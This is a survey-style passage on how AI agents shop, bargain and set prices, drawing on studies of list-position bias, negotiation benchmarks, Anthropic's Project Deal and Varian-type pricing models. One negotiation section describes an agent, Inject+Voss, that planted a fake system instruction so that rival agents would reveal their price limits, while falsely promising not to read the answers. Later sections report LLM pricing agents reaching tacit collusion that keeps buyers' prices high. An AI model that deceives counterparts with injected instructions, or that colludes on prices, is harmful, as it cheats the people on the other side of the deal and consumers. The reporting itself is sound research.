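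An even split is a debatable standard, because if five tools are equally good and cost the same, a buyer loses nothing when its agent always picks the same one, although the other four sellers lose sales. The buyer starts to lose money when the favourite tool's seller raises the price and the agent doesn't switch. Blankenstein and colleagues did not vary prices, so their results can't show how large an increase agents would tolerate. They cut the bias substantially by filtering out unsuitable tools and choosing at random among the rest. Where prices differ, weighting the random choice towards cheaper tools would keep some of that benefit while still taking price into account.

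### Whether newer models are less biased

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) provides the best evidence that list position now costs buyers less. It measured how large a price difference would overcome an agent's preference for the first product listed. At equal prices, every model almost always chose the first product. For models that respond well to price, however, a difference of at most 3.2% was enough to overcome that preference, so position mainly breaks ties. The difference needed was 14% for GPT-4o mini and more than 80% for Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B, two small models that largely ignore price.

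That 3.2% is far below the 113% for Claude Sonnet 4 in the mock shop, but the two numbers don't measure progress over time. The products in the mock shop differed in brand, features, ratings and reviews, so agents had no obvious best choice and position had more room to influence them. *A Cue's Hidden Price* also found that the preference for the first product became nearly absolute when agents saw images.

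Other recent work finds that the biases persist. A poster on the mock-shop study by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues adds Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. It again finds that the effect of position varies by model, and that sponsored labels make a product less likely to be chosen while endorsements make it more likely, but it doesn't report the size of these effects. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2026) similarly varied prices, ratings and persuasive cues, and found large, predictable shifts in what agents bought. As described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to stop at the first page of a steered shop, which suggests that position can still mislead a strong model when the catalogue is long. No one appears to have published price equivalents for the leading models of autumn 2026.

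Simulations of whole markets have to assume a size for the position effect. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) uses a logit score in which the best position adds 1.30, while price and quality together change the score by only about 0.15. It bases this partly on tests that didn't involve purchases and instead measured how accurately models use information in different places. The assumed effect is much too strong for an agent that gives up the first product to save 3.2%.

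### When many buyers use the same model

Different people usually misjudge a product in different ways. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue that agents' mistakes don't distort market prices if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average zero. If agents share a bias, or someone manipulates them all in the same way, prices may stop reflecting what people want.

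In the earlier example, Seller B's $11 product is worth $20 to the buyer and Seller C's $13 product is worth $23, so C's is the better buy by $1. Suppose that agents misjudge the value of C's product by $2, too high or too low with equal probability. An agent that guesses too low buys from B. If 10,000 buyers have agents that err independently, C sells about 5,000 units, and the number will rarely be off by more than 100. If all the agents use one model with one shared error, C sells either 10,000 units or none. The expected loss is 50 cents per buyer in both cases, but C can plan for sales of about 5,000 and may not survive selling nothing. Even independent errors don't cancel completely here, because every buyer would have done better to buy from C. They cancel only when they push as many buyers towards a product as away from it.

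The *2025 AI Agent Index* examined 30 widely used agent products of all kinds and found that nearly all rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Using several families helps only where their biases differ. In the mock shop, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time and the other two models chose it about 25% of the time, but none of the three ever chose certain brands of stapler. Blankenstein and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 mini, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and the largest Qwen3 model tended to favour the same tools.

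A model update can shift market shares even when the products stay the same. During the study by Allouah and colleagues, Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. One Fitbit watch lost 25 percentage points of market share, and the best-selling toilet paper changed from Cottonelle to Angel Soft. The release favoured products in the top row, whereas the preview had slightly favoured the bottom row. Gemini 2.5 Flash's behaviour also changed while its name stayed the same. Between early August and late September 2025, the effect of a top-row position on its choices rose from the equivalent of 17% of the price to about 40%, based on the published weights. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 hardly changed.

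Shared errors can sometimes help buyers. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Dai and Koh (2024) in which distorted choices lower prices enough to leave consumers better off, even after counting the bad purchases. In the example with B and C, if agents are accurate, C can charge just under $14 and still beat B. If every agent undervalues C by $2, C has to charge just under $12, and each buyer gets a $23 product for $2 less. But if C can't cover its costs at that price, it leaves the market and buyers can only get B.

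### Misjudged prices and unstated preferences

An agent that pays $2 more for a better rating may have misjudged the price, or its user may never have said what the rating was worth. We can't tell which from the logit weights. Allouah and colleagues asked agents for something that would suit a typical person but didn't say how much more to pay for a higher rating, so we can't call GPT-4.1 wrong for accepting a 67% higher price for a tenth of a star. Buying the more expensive of two identical products is a clear mistake. Paying more for a product because of its position is less clearly one. Position was random, but the agents didn't know that, and in a real shop a high position can be a sign of quality.

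The researchers also tried telling agents more. An instruction to ignore position hardly changed the results for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. Adding the sentence "The user is price sensitive" changed them dramatically:

| Model | Price weight, before and after | Value of the top row, before and after | Value of 0.1 in rating, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −1.7 → −5.6 | 105% → 11% | 32% → 4% |
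| GPT-4.1 | −1.6 → −9.2 | 97% → 7% | 64% → 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.0 → −6.6 | 40% → −3% | 34% → 2% |

The percentages are calculated from the September 2025 weights. With the added sentence, a better position is worth much less, and "Overall Pick" has almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. This suggests that much of the apparent bias comes from agents deciding for themselves what their instructions leave out. But the added sentence doesn't give them the buyer's own preferences. A shopper who calls herself price sensitive might still pay 15% more for a better product, and none of the three models would pay that much more for a rating a tenth of a star higher.

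To find out whether an agent misjudges price, researchers would have to tell it how much the buyer is willing to trade price against other product features, then check whether it applies that rate. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) points out that existing studies of shopping agents record which product a model selects, not how much the buyer benefits.

Hadfield and Koh compare the problem to writing contracts, because nobody can list in advance what they would want in every situation. Designers therefore have to decide when an agent should fill in the gaps and when it should ask. In *Project Deal*, an Anthropic trial in which agents traded real goods on behalf of volunteers, the company's Claude model first interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The interviews supply reservation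 prices, but a buyer's price limit for a bicycle doesn't show how much more a newer one is worth to them. An agent could ask about that once it has real offers, for instance by having the buyer choose between B at $11 and C at $13. The agent's questions also need checking, because an agent that asks about battery life and never about budget is likely to end up recommending a more expensive laptop.

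## How buyer and seller agents bargain over a price

A principal's reservation price determines when its agent should walk away, but the agent must still decide what to offer and how much to concede. The range between the two sides' reservation prices is called the bargaining zone. For the diner who would pay up to $20 and the restaurant that would accept as little as $8, the zone is $12 wide, which is the surplus they divide. If the restaurant needed at least $21, there would be no bargaining zone, and the agents should end the conversation without a deal.

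Each side's limit depends on its alternatives. If the diner can get the same meal next door for $13, she shouldn't pay more than $13 here, even if she has $50 to spend, so the zone shrinks to $5. An agent that treats her budget as her reservation price may therefore overpay.

### Patience, opening offers and budgets

In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of bargaining, the two sides take turns proposing a price until one of them accepts. A deal loses value with each round of delay, so a buyer with a discount factor of 0.9 values a deal made one round later at 90% of the same deal made now. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) uses Rubinstein's model as one of its benchmarks for language models.

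The side making an offer should give the other just enough that refusing and making a counteroffer would gain it nothing. Let x be the buyer's share of the surplus when the buyer proposes, y the seller's share when the seller proposes, and δB and δS their discount factors. Then

1 − x = δS × y and 1 − y = δB × x, so x = (1 − δS) ÷ (1 − δB × δS)

If the diner makes the first offer, the model gives these results:

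| Diner's discount factor | Restaurant's discount factor | Diner's share of the $12 | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 53% | $13.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 94% | $8.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 16% | $18.13 |

The more patient side gets more. The restaurant accepts immediately in all three cases, because both sides can work out what would happen if it refused.

Bargainers seldom know each other's limits, so they guess them from the offers and concede in steps. In Project Deal, a trial in which Anthropic's Claude models traded volunteers' belongings, a seller agent asked about $75 for a worn folding bicycle. The buyer agent mentioned its faults and offered $55, the seller agent proposed splitting the difference, and they settled on $65. If the seller agent had opened at $95 and the buyer agent had still offered $55, splitting the difference would have given $75. Negotiation researchers use the term "anchor"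 for an opening number that pulls the final price towards it.

A buyer that reveals the most it would pay lets the seller ask for just under that amount. For example, a restaurant that learns a diner would pay $20 can ask for $19 and expect her to accept, because she still gains a dollar. She can't push the restaurant down to $9 in the same way unless she learns that it would accept $8.

Zhu and colleagues saw this happen in simulated negotiations over real electronic devices, vehicles and homes. Each of nine models bargained with every model, including itself, as both buyer and seller over 50 products. Both agents saw the retail price. Only the seller saw the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated, and only the buyer saw its budget, which ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. The researchers told buyer agents to get the lowest possible price and not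 to reveal the budget unless necessary.

Some buyer agents paid more than the retail price when given the largest budget. In the transcripts the researchers examined, the seller often asked for the budget early, the buyer told the seller, and the seller then quoted a price close to it. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two small Qwen2.5 models made this mistake, while GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and the DeepSeek models did not.

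Larger budgets also led to smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly 9 percentage points between the largest and smallest budgets. Zhu and colleagues found that agents with plenty of money tended to accept the first price within their budget. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because a buyer that can spend only the wholesale price can buy only at a deep discount. Still, giving an agent a limit based on what the product costs elsewhere is safer than giving it an account balance.

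A seller can also trick a buyer's agent into revealing its limit. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran a competition between agents that followed instructions written by people. One agent, Inject+Voss, sent its counterparts what looked like a system instruction to list their offers, from opening to best and final. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), the agent assured them that it would not see the answers. Inject+Voss was among the best at claiming value for itself. An agent can't reveal a limit it has never seen, so a principal could keep the true limit in separate software that approves or blocks each deal. The agent would then have to bargain without knowing how far it can go.

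### When only the buyer knows the demand

MIT Sloan reports that companies including Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use agents to negotiate with suppliers. The buyer in these negotiations often knows something that affects how much surplus there is to divide. Liang and Xu simulated a supplier that makes a product for $30 a unit and a retailer that resells it for $60. The retailer knows whether its demand is high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. The supplier knows only that the two are equally likely. The two sides bargain over a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and neither earns anything without a deal.

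A retailer with high demand has a reason to pose as one with low demand, because a supplier that expects less surplus will ask for less money. A retailer with low demand wants to prove that it isn't bluffing, for example by ordering a quantity that would be too small for a high-demand retailer. Economic theory predicts how fully rational agents would bargain in this situation, and Liang and Xu compared the behavior of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba with that prediction. They ran 9,840 negotiations, including 2,160 in which a model bargained with a copy of itself.

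In those 2,160 negotiations, the agents agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the largest possible surplus. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with the 1.25 that theory predicts. At the discount factors Liang and Xu set, the delay used up 21% to 34% of the surplus. A real company would lose much less, because a round between two agents takes seconds, and Liang and Xu treat the figure as a stress test.

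The agents partly followed the theory. Low-demand retailers tried to signal their low demand in 65% of their turns on average, and high-demand retailers posed as low-demand ones in 14%. But the high-demand retailers bluffed least when they were impatient, which is when they should bluff most in theory. Suppliers that moved first proposed 60.5 units on average, about midway between what the two kinds of retailer needed. In theory, they should have made an offer that suited only the high-demand retailer and waited for a low-demand one to make a counteroffer.

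The agents also divided the surplus more evenly than the theory predicts. When the supplier was much more patient, the retailer should have received about 13% but got 40%. When the retailer was much more patient, it should have received about 91% but got 71%. Patience still affected the division more than the model's capability, the level of demand or who moved first. Liang and Xu attribute to patience 90% of the variation that these four factors explain, but together the factors explain only about 15% of the total variation.

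Liang and Xu point out that a company can set its agent's patience in the instructions, regardless of how much the company loses from delay. In the main experiment, however, the researchers told each agent both agents' discount factors. In a real negotiation, an agent would have to guess from the other agent's offers how patient it was, and might guess wrong.

### Deals that one side should have refused

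Both studies also recorded deals outside the bargaining zone, which the researchers had instructed the agents to reject. These are the rates for seven of the nine models that Zhu and colleagues tested:

| Model | As buyer, exceeded its budget | As seller, sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
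| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |

The researchers rated o3 the strongest negotiator overall, but it exceeded its budget more often than GPT-4o-mini did. Most models sold at a loss more often when the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, so that no price could suit both sides. In those negotiations, Qwen2.5-7B sold at a loss almost 18.5% of the time. Some weak buyer agents kept haggling after the seller had stated its lowest price, until the conversation reached its limit of 30 rounds.

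In the supply-chain simulation, at least one side accepted an expected loss in 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models, 0.6% between mid-range ones and none between the most capable. GPT-4o-mini did worst, at 36.2%, despite being careful with budgets. In 109 of the 138 cases of expected loss, the retailer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from reselling the goods. This mistake is easier to make than exceeding a budget, because the agent has to estimate revenue from uncertain demand rather than just compare two numbers. Ordinary software can do either calculation before a deal becomes binding, which would prevent most of these losses without a better negotiator.

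### What happens when one agent is stronger

Such checks don't help a principal whose agent stays within its limits but gets a worse price than another agent would have. Zhu and colleagues measured that loss by comparing 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed, with DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent. Replacing the buyer with one of three weaker models raised the price by 1.1% to 2.1%, while replacing the seller lowered it by 7% to 14%. The researchers describe the lower price as the seller earning less, but the percentages refer to the payment before costs. If a seller's costs are 80% of the original price, a 14% lower payment removes 70% of its profit.

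In December 2025, Anthropic ran Project Deal, a market in which Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees, each with a budget of $100. The agents listed goods, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, its leading model at the time, represented everyone. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of being represented by Opus or by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants exchanged the actual goods sold in one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

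In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, or about 13% and 12% of the average price of $20.05. The same buyer paid $65 for a bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The price estimates cover only completed deals, and Anthropic notes that they may be too high if Opus also found better opportunities.

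The participants with Haiku did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. The survey even showed them the results of all four markets, a comparison ordinary customers would never get. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. With so few people, this split is consistent with either no preference or a moderate preference for Opus. No one handed over goods or money under Haiku's deals, and people may look harder at a price they really have to pay.

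Liang and Xu also found that stronger agents captured more of the surplus when they compared OpenAI models. Against a GPT-5-mini seller, using GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5-mini raised the buyer's share from 42% to 52%. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, the same upgrade raised it only from 35% to 38%. Upgrading the seller raised the seller's share by 7 to 14 percentage points, depending on the buyer, so the choice of model mattered more for the seller, as Zhu and colleagues also found.

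Between companies, no single ranking holds. The next table gives the buyer's share of the surplus for each pairing of the three companies' leading models in the study:

| Buyer | GPT-5.2 selling | Gemini 3 Pro selling | Qwen3-Max selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 43% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 54% | 79% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59% | 61% | 91% |

Qwen3-Max got the largest share as a buyer and GPT-5.2 the smallest, whichever model was selling. But Qwen3-Max was the weakest seller against every buyer. Liang and Xu call Gemini 3 Pro the strongest because it did best on average over both roles in the mixed pairings. A company that only buys, however, would have done better with Qwen3-Max. These results come from one set of instructions in one kind of negotiation.

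*LLM Rationalis?* compared people with four leading models and found that better models did not negotiate better. The models tended to anchor at one end of the bargaining zone whatever their leverage, while people adapted to the situation. Zhu and colleagues, however, found steady improvement with size among six Qwen2.5 models, but the smallest had only half a billion parameters, and gains at that level may not continue among leading models.

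### Whether better instructions can make up for a weaker model

The competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues isolates the effect of instructions, because every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini. The 278 participants, from more than 40 countries, wrote and refined instructions for agents that then played 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, the agents negotiated a chair's price, a rental contract and an employment contract. The contracts covered several issues, so the agents could increase the total surplus by conceding on issues that mattered less to them in return for concessions on issues that mattered more.

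The researchers had GPT-4.5 score each set of instructions for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness. Warm agents earned fewer points per deal but did better overall because they reached more agreements. Dominant agents earned more per deal, but their conversations ran longer and more often ended without a deal. In the restaurant example, an agent that wins $8 of the $12 surplus but reaches a deal only half the time averages $4 per negotiation, while one that settles for $5 and reaches a deal 90% of the time averages $4.50.

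One agent, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to use ruthless tactics, and its counterparts routinely walked away. "Therapist 2.0", which had instructions to build rapport and then use what it learned to extract as much value as possible, did well on both agreements and value. The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared for each of its nearly 400 negotiations by working out its goals, the importance of each issue and its walk-away point.

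These results don't prove that warmth itself produced the gains. Participants chose their own styles, and instructions that sound warm may also be better written. The competition awarded points for the impression an agent left on its counterpart, so participants had a reason to combine warmth with their best strategies.

In Project Deal, asking for an aggressive agent made no measurable difference. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but almost entirely because those sellers had set higher asking prices in their interviews. The trial's 69 participants may have been too few to detect a small effect. Its interviews also lasted less than ten minutes, whereas competitors had days to test and rewrite their instructions. Careful preparation like NegoMate's may help a weaker model, but no study here tests whether it lets that model match a stronger one.

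### Whether people with weaker agents will keep losing

Zhu and colleagues worry about consumers who bargain with small models on their phones against merchants with large ones. On a single meal, ten percentage points of the diner's $12 surplus is only $1.20, but a 2% higher price on a $500,000 home is $10,000. Someone whose agent is weaker than most also loses a little on nearly every purchase, so the losses add up instead of averaging out.

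Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to using a better model. Going by the prices and amounts of text that Vaccaro and colleagues report, one negotiation over a chair cost about 1.3 cents with GPT-4o and a tenth of a cent with GPT-4o-mini. Anyone who knew that a stronger agent would save them $2.45 on a purchase would pay the extra cent. The results from Project Deal are troubling because people may not know this. A company that provides a free shopping agent also pays for the model, while its customers pay the higher prices that result from a weaker one.

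Newer models have reduced some of the risk. In the supply-chain study, the more capable models almost never agreed to deals at an expected loss. But the price gap between strong and weak models from the same company remained, as the comparisons of Opus with Haiku and GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini show. None of these studies covers the leading models of autumn 2026. A gap can persist even if every agent improves, because the surplus is limited and each side's share depends on how its agent compares with the other.

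Posted prices would remove the advantage of haggling well, since every buyer would pay the same, but they would not necessarily make buyers better off. Suppose a meal costs a restaurant $8 to make, and it has two customers, one who would pay up to $20 and one who would pay up to $10. If the restaurant bargains with each and they settle halfway between its cost and the customer's limit, it sells at $14 and $9 and earns $7 in total. If it has to post one price and has no competitors, it earns the most by charging $20. The first customer then gains nothing, and the second doesn't buy. A weak agent could still cost its principal money by missing the best offer, as many did in the simulated shops.

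Competition protects buyers under either system. If the first customer can get an equally good meal elsewhere for $11, her agent bargains only over the range from $8 to $11, and a disadvantage of ten percentage points costs her 30 cents instead of $1.20. She may therefore gain more from an agent that finds the $11 meal than from one that haggles well.

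## How seller agents compete when buyers compare every price

If every buyer agent takes the lowest price, sellers of identical goods undercut one another until the price reaches cost. Restaurants whose meals cost $8 to make would end up charging $8. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and two sellers are enough if each can serve every customer.

*Shopbots and Pricebots* (Greenwald and Kephart, 1999) contrasts a market where buyers compare every price with one where each buyer visits one seller at random. In the second market, a seller can't attract buyers by cutting its price, so every seller charges the most that buyers will pay. Shopbots are programs that compare prices for buyers, and pricebots are programs that set prices for sellers.

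### When only some buyers compare

Most markets fall between these extremes. Buyers who use agents don't necessarily compare prices, because an agent may accept the first offer it receives.

The economist Hal Varian, in *A Model of Sales* (1980), worked out the prices sellers charge when a share λ of buyers compare all n sellers and the rest visit one at random. In his model, every seller has the same unit cost, c, and every buyer will pay up to v.

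No single price can last in this market. If all sellers charge the same price above cost, one of them can win every comparing buyer by charging slightly less. If they all charge cost, one of them can do better by charging v to the buyers who don't compare. Each seller therefore varies its price at random, so that rivals can't reliably undercut it. Varian explains shop sales as deliberate price variation of this kind.

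Let F(p) be the probability that a seller charges p or less. A seller that charges p always gets its share of the buyers who don't compare, (1 − λ)/n. It also gets the comparing buyers if all n − 1 rivals charge more, which happens with probability (1 − F(p))^(n−1). A seller that charges v sells only to buyers who don't compare. Sellers will use a range of prices only if every price in it earns the same profit, so

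(p − c)[(1 − λ)/n + λ(1 − F(p))^(n−1)] = (v − c)(1 − λ)/n

Rearranging this gives the distribution of prices:

(1 − F(p))^(n−1) = (1 − λ)(v − p) ÷ [nλ(p − c)]

At the lowest price that anyone charges, F is zero, and the equation gives

lowest price = c + (v − c)(1 − λ) ÷ (1 − λ + nλ)

Each of the n sellers earns (v − c)(1 − λ)/n per buyer in the market. Together they earn (v − c)(1 − λ) per buyer, so the average buyer pays that much above cost.

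With two sellers, no unit cost and buyers who will pay up to $100, the prices are as follows:

| Share of buyers who compare | Lowest price charged | Average price paid | Average paid by those who don't compare | Average paid by those who compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $81.82 | $90.00 | $90.30 | $87.28 |
| 50% | $33.33 | $50.00 | $54.93 | $45.07 |
| 90% | $5.26 | $10.00 | $16.36 | $9.29 |
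| 99% | $0.50 | $1.00 | $2.67 | $0.98 |

Buyers who don't compare benefit from those who do, because a seller that can't tell them apart has to offer both the same price. When the share of comparing buyers rises from 50% to 90%, the others save almost $39. They would lose this protection if seller agents could tell from a conversation which buyers had no other quotes and charge them more.

Comparing prices saves a buyer $9.86 when half of the other buyers compare, but only $1.69 when 99% do. If comparing takes time or money worth more than $1.69, some buyers will stop, and prices will stay above sellers' costs. Agents can bring prices closer to those costs by making comparison take almost no time or money.

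Adding sellers doesn't change the average price buyers pay in this model, but it lowers the price for buyers who compare and raises it for those who don't. With five sellers instead of two, and half of buyers comparing, those who compare pay about $32 and the others about $68. Each seller is less likely to be the cheapest, so it more often gives up on the comparing buyers and charges close to $100.

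Varian's own version lets new shops open until profits disappear. He finds that adding buyers who don't compare prices raises the price they pay. He also concludes that it lowers the price for buyers who do compare. But in an example where no shop charges less than 0.50, his formula gives an average lowest price of 0.31, so the formula must contain an error and can't support that second conclusion.

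### Undercutting and sudden price increases

To set prices in this way, a seller has to know how many buyers compare prices and assume that its rivals have done the same calculation. Greenwald and Kephart thought this was unrealistic, so they simulated simpler pricebots. One kind picks the price that would earn the most if its rivals kept their current prices.

Such short-sighted repricing produces a cycle. Suppose sellers A and B have 100 buyers. Fifty compare prices, 25 go only to A, and 25 go only to B. Unit cost is again zero, each buyer will pay up to $100, and prices are in whole dollars.

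1. A charges $100. B charges $99 and sells to its own 25 buyers and all 50 who compare, which earns it $7,425. A earns $2,500.
2. A cuts its price to $98, B answers with $97, and they continue a dollar at a time.
3. When A reaches $34, B could charge $33 and earn $2,475. Instead it goes back to $100 and earns $2,500 from its own 25 buyers.
4. A now has the lower price by a wide margin. It raises its price to $99, keeps the comparing buyers and earns $7,425 instead of $2,550.
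5. B charges $98, and the decline starts again.

The lowest price in the cycle is near $33.33, as in Varian's model, because the seller faces the same choice between winning the comparing buyers and charging the others $100. However, buyers pay more on average over the cycle, about $67 if they buy at a steady rate, compared with $50 when sellers vary their prices at random. With 90% of buyers comparing, the cycle averages about $53 instead of $10. The price falls to about $6 but is well above that for most of the cycle.

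Greenwald and Kephart found the same pattern in a simulation with five sellers and 1,000 buyers, 75% of whom compared prices. Unit cost was 0.50 and buyers would pay up to 1.00. Prices fell steadily to about 0.53, then jumped back to about 1.00. Each seller earned 0.0515 per unit sold in the market, about twice the 0.0255 it earned with random pricing. Sellers earned 0.0841 with another pricebot, which ignored rivals and kept moving the price in whichever direction raised profit. This amounts to tacit collusion.

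A seller that repriced faster than its rivals earned more because it undercut them more often than they undercut it. Greenwald and Kephart expected this to cause an arms race, in which a bookseller's pricebot might request a million prices an hour. They suggested that shopbots limit these requests by charging for price information.

Economists call this pattern an Edgeworth cycle. Allison and Sacks also find it in *Dynamic Price Competition and Evolutionary Behavior with Search*, where short-sighted sellers face buyers who decide whether to search for more prices. In their model, the seller with more existing customers ends each decline by raising its price. In the example above, if A had 35 buyers of its own and B had 15, A would raise its price once the decline reached about $41, while B would be willing to keep cutting to about $23.

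In earlier work, Kephart predicted that price wars might be much more common among agents than among people. Agents switch sellers more readily and can change prices more cheaply, and he thought they might find it too difficult to work out rivals' future moves.

### Language models as price setters

Language models can reason about how a rival will respond to a price cut. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested how models use that ability as sellers in a market where every buyer takes the lowest price. Each unit cost the seller 0.10, and buyers would pay up to 0.36. In each period, the seller with the lowest price sold all 1,000 units, and sellers who tied for the lowest price split them equally.

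Many of the sellers had to choose from 21 prices spaced 0.013 apart. With two such sellers, prices up to 0.126 count as competitive, because a seller earns as much by sharing the market at 0.126 as by winning all of it at 0.113, the next price down.

Most of the agents ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which the researchers deployed in two main ways. A full-history agent set one price every period after reading the record of the last 100 periods, including its rival's prices. A summary agent saw only a summary of its own results at each price. Every 25 or 50 periods, it assigned a probability to each of the 21 prices, and software drew its prices from those probabilities.

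| Sellers | Average market price | Buyers' share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Two full-history agents | 0.322 | 15% |
| Two summary agents | 0.113 | 95% |
| A summary agent and a conventional learning algorithm | 0.142 to 0.173 | 72% to 84% |
| Two conventional algorithms, excluding one called UCB | 0.124 | 91% |

Full-history agents kept prices high even though every buyer compared every price, so comparison by buyer agents can't guarantee low prices. The full-history result comes from five runs of 300 periods each, and the summary-agent result comes from ten runs of 2,000 periods for each version.

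The instructions alone don't explain the difference. Both the full-history agents and the summary agents that chose every 50 periods had to make long-run profit their top priority, but those summary agents still competed the price down to 0.113.

To find out which feature mattered, Bichler and colleagues changed the full-history agent in a second market, where the two sellers' goods differed. They scored prices from 0, the competitive level, to 1, the level that maximises the sellers' joint profit. The original agents scored 0.97. Having them choose probabilities instead of a single price did not lower the score. Replacing the full record with a summary lowered it to 0.53. Hiding the rival's prices lowered it to 0.56, though individual runs ranged from about 0.25 to 0.93. Both changes together lowered it to 0.31, and also adding probabilities and 50-period intervals lowered it to 0.14, slightly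 above the competitive level.

The information an agent sees matters more than the form of its answer. Agents that saw the full history often wrote that undercutting would lead the rival to cut its future prices, which is the reasoning behind tacit collusion. Agents that saw a summary mostly wrote about which prices had sold well.

Sellers have a reason to adopt either kind of agent. Summary agents earned 71% to 72% of total profit against four conventional algorithms, mainly by undercutting them. Those algorithms learn slowly, and the test lasted only 2,000 periods. When neither seller's algorithm used the rival's prices, a market typically took about 600,000 periods to become competitive. A full-history agent earned 63% of profit in a single run against one slow algorithm. But a faster algorithm that used the agent's prices stayed one or two steps below them and took 71% of the profit.

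Results varied widely in markets that mixed kinds of agents, and the researchers ran each combination only once. They paired a full-history agent with one that received a summary but repriced every period. When both could see each other's prices, the market price averaged 0.356 over the last 100 periods, and buyers kept 2% of the surplus. When the summary agent couldn't see the full-history agent's prices, the average was 0.26. In three-seller markets with both kinds of agents, prices ended between 0.112 and 0.118.

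More sellers did not reliably bring lower prices. With three full-history agents, the price repeatedly fell towards cost and jumped back up, much like the cycles of 1999. Four full-history agents all settled on the maximum of 0.36. It is unclear from these runs whether a fourth seller tends to raise prices, but four sellers may not be enough to lower them. Two full-history agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra with medium reasoning also kept prices high, averaging about 0.29.

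All of these markets are simulations. Bichler and colleagues note that Anthropic has published a blueprint for merchant agents that can prepare price changes for a person to approve, so similar systems may soon set real prices.

### Buyers and sellers in a double auction

In the markets described so far, only sellers set prices. In a double auction, the format most stock exchanges use, buyers and sellers both post offers, and they trade when one side accepts the other's offer. The economist Vernon Smith showed in 1962 that people trading this way soon approach the competitive price, even though each knows only the most they would pay or the least they would accept.

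Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated Smith's experiment with language models. Their market had 11 buyers and 11 sellers, and each group's reservation prices ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in 25-cent steps. At $2.00, six buyers are willing to buy and six sellers are willing to sell, so theory predicts six trades a round at that price. These trades create $7.50 of surplus in total. The sixth adds none because its buyer and seller both have a reservation price of $2.00.

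Each run had five rounds of up to 300 turns. On each turn, software picked a trader at random, and the trader could improve on the best offer from its own side or accept the best offer from the other side. Everyone could trade once per round and see all earlier offers. The researchers ran the market ten times with each of three models, using the same model for all 22 traders. This table compares the first and fifth rounds:

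| Traders | Trades | Average price | Typical distance from $2.00 | Share of surplus captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.6 → 3.5 | $2.00 → $1.82 | 40¢ → 31¢ | 47% → 67% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5 → 6.2 | $2.33 → $2.13 | 55¢ → 23¢ | 79% → 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 → 4.1 | $1.94 → $2.24 | 49¢ → 56¢ | 83% → 72% |
| People, 1962 | 5 → 6 | $1.80 → $2.03 | 24¢ → 7¢ | Not given |

None of the models fully reached the predicted result. GPT-5.4 mini came closest and was the only one to improve steadily, as people did, but in the last round its prices were still about three times as spread out as people's. GPT-5.4's average price in the first round was exactly right only because high and low prices cancelled out. In the fourth round it made just 2.2 trades and captured 36% of the surplus.

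The models lost surplus mostly by holding out for a better price. They usually improved on the best offer by one cent, the smallest step that put them in front. Closing a $1 gap this way takes about 100 of a round's 300 turns. GPT-5.4 traders rarely accepted an offer until the gap had almost closed, while Gemini traders accepted when the gap was still about 50 cents on average. GPT-5.4 mini's buyers moved faster than its sellers, and nearly 40% of their improvements were larger than 25 cents. This helped trades go through and probably also explains why prices stayed above $2.00.

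More turns might have produced more trades. Struski and colleagues argue that slow convergence is harmful because a market wastes surplus until it converges. The harm is smaller for software that can take hundreds of turns quickly, unless the market closes first or the model fees for each turn are high.

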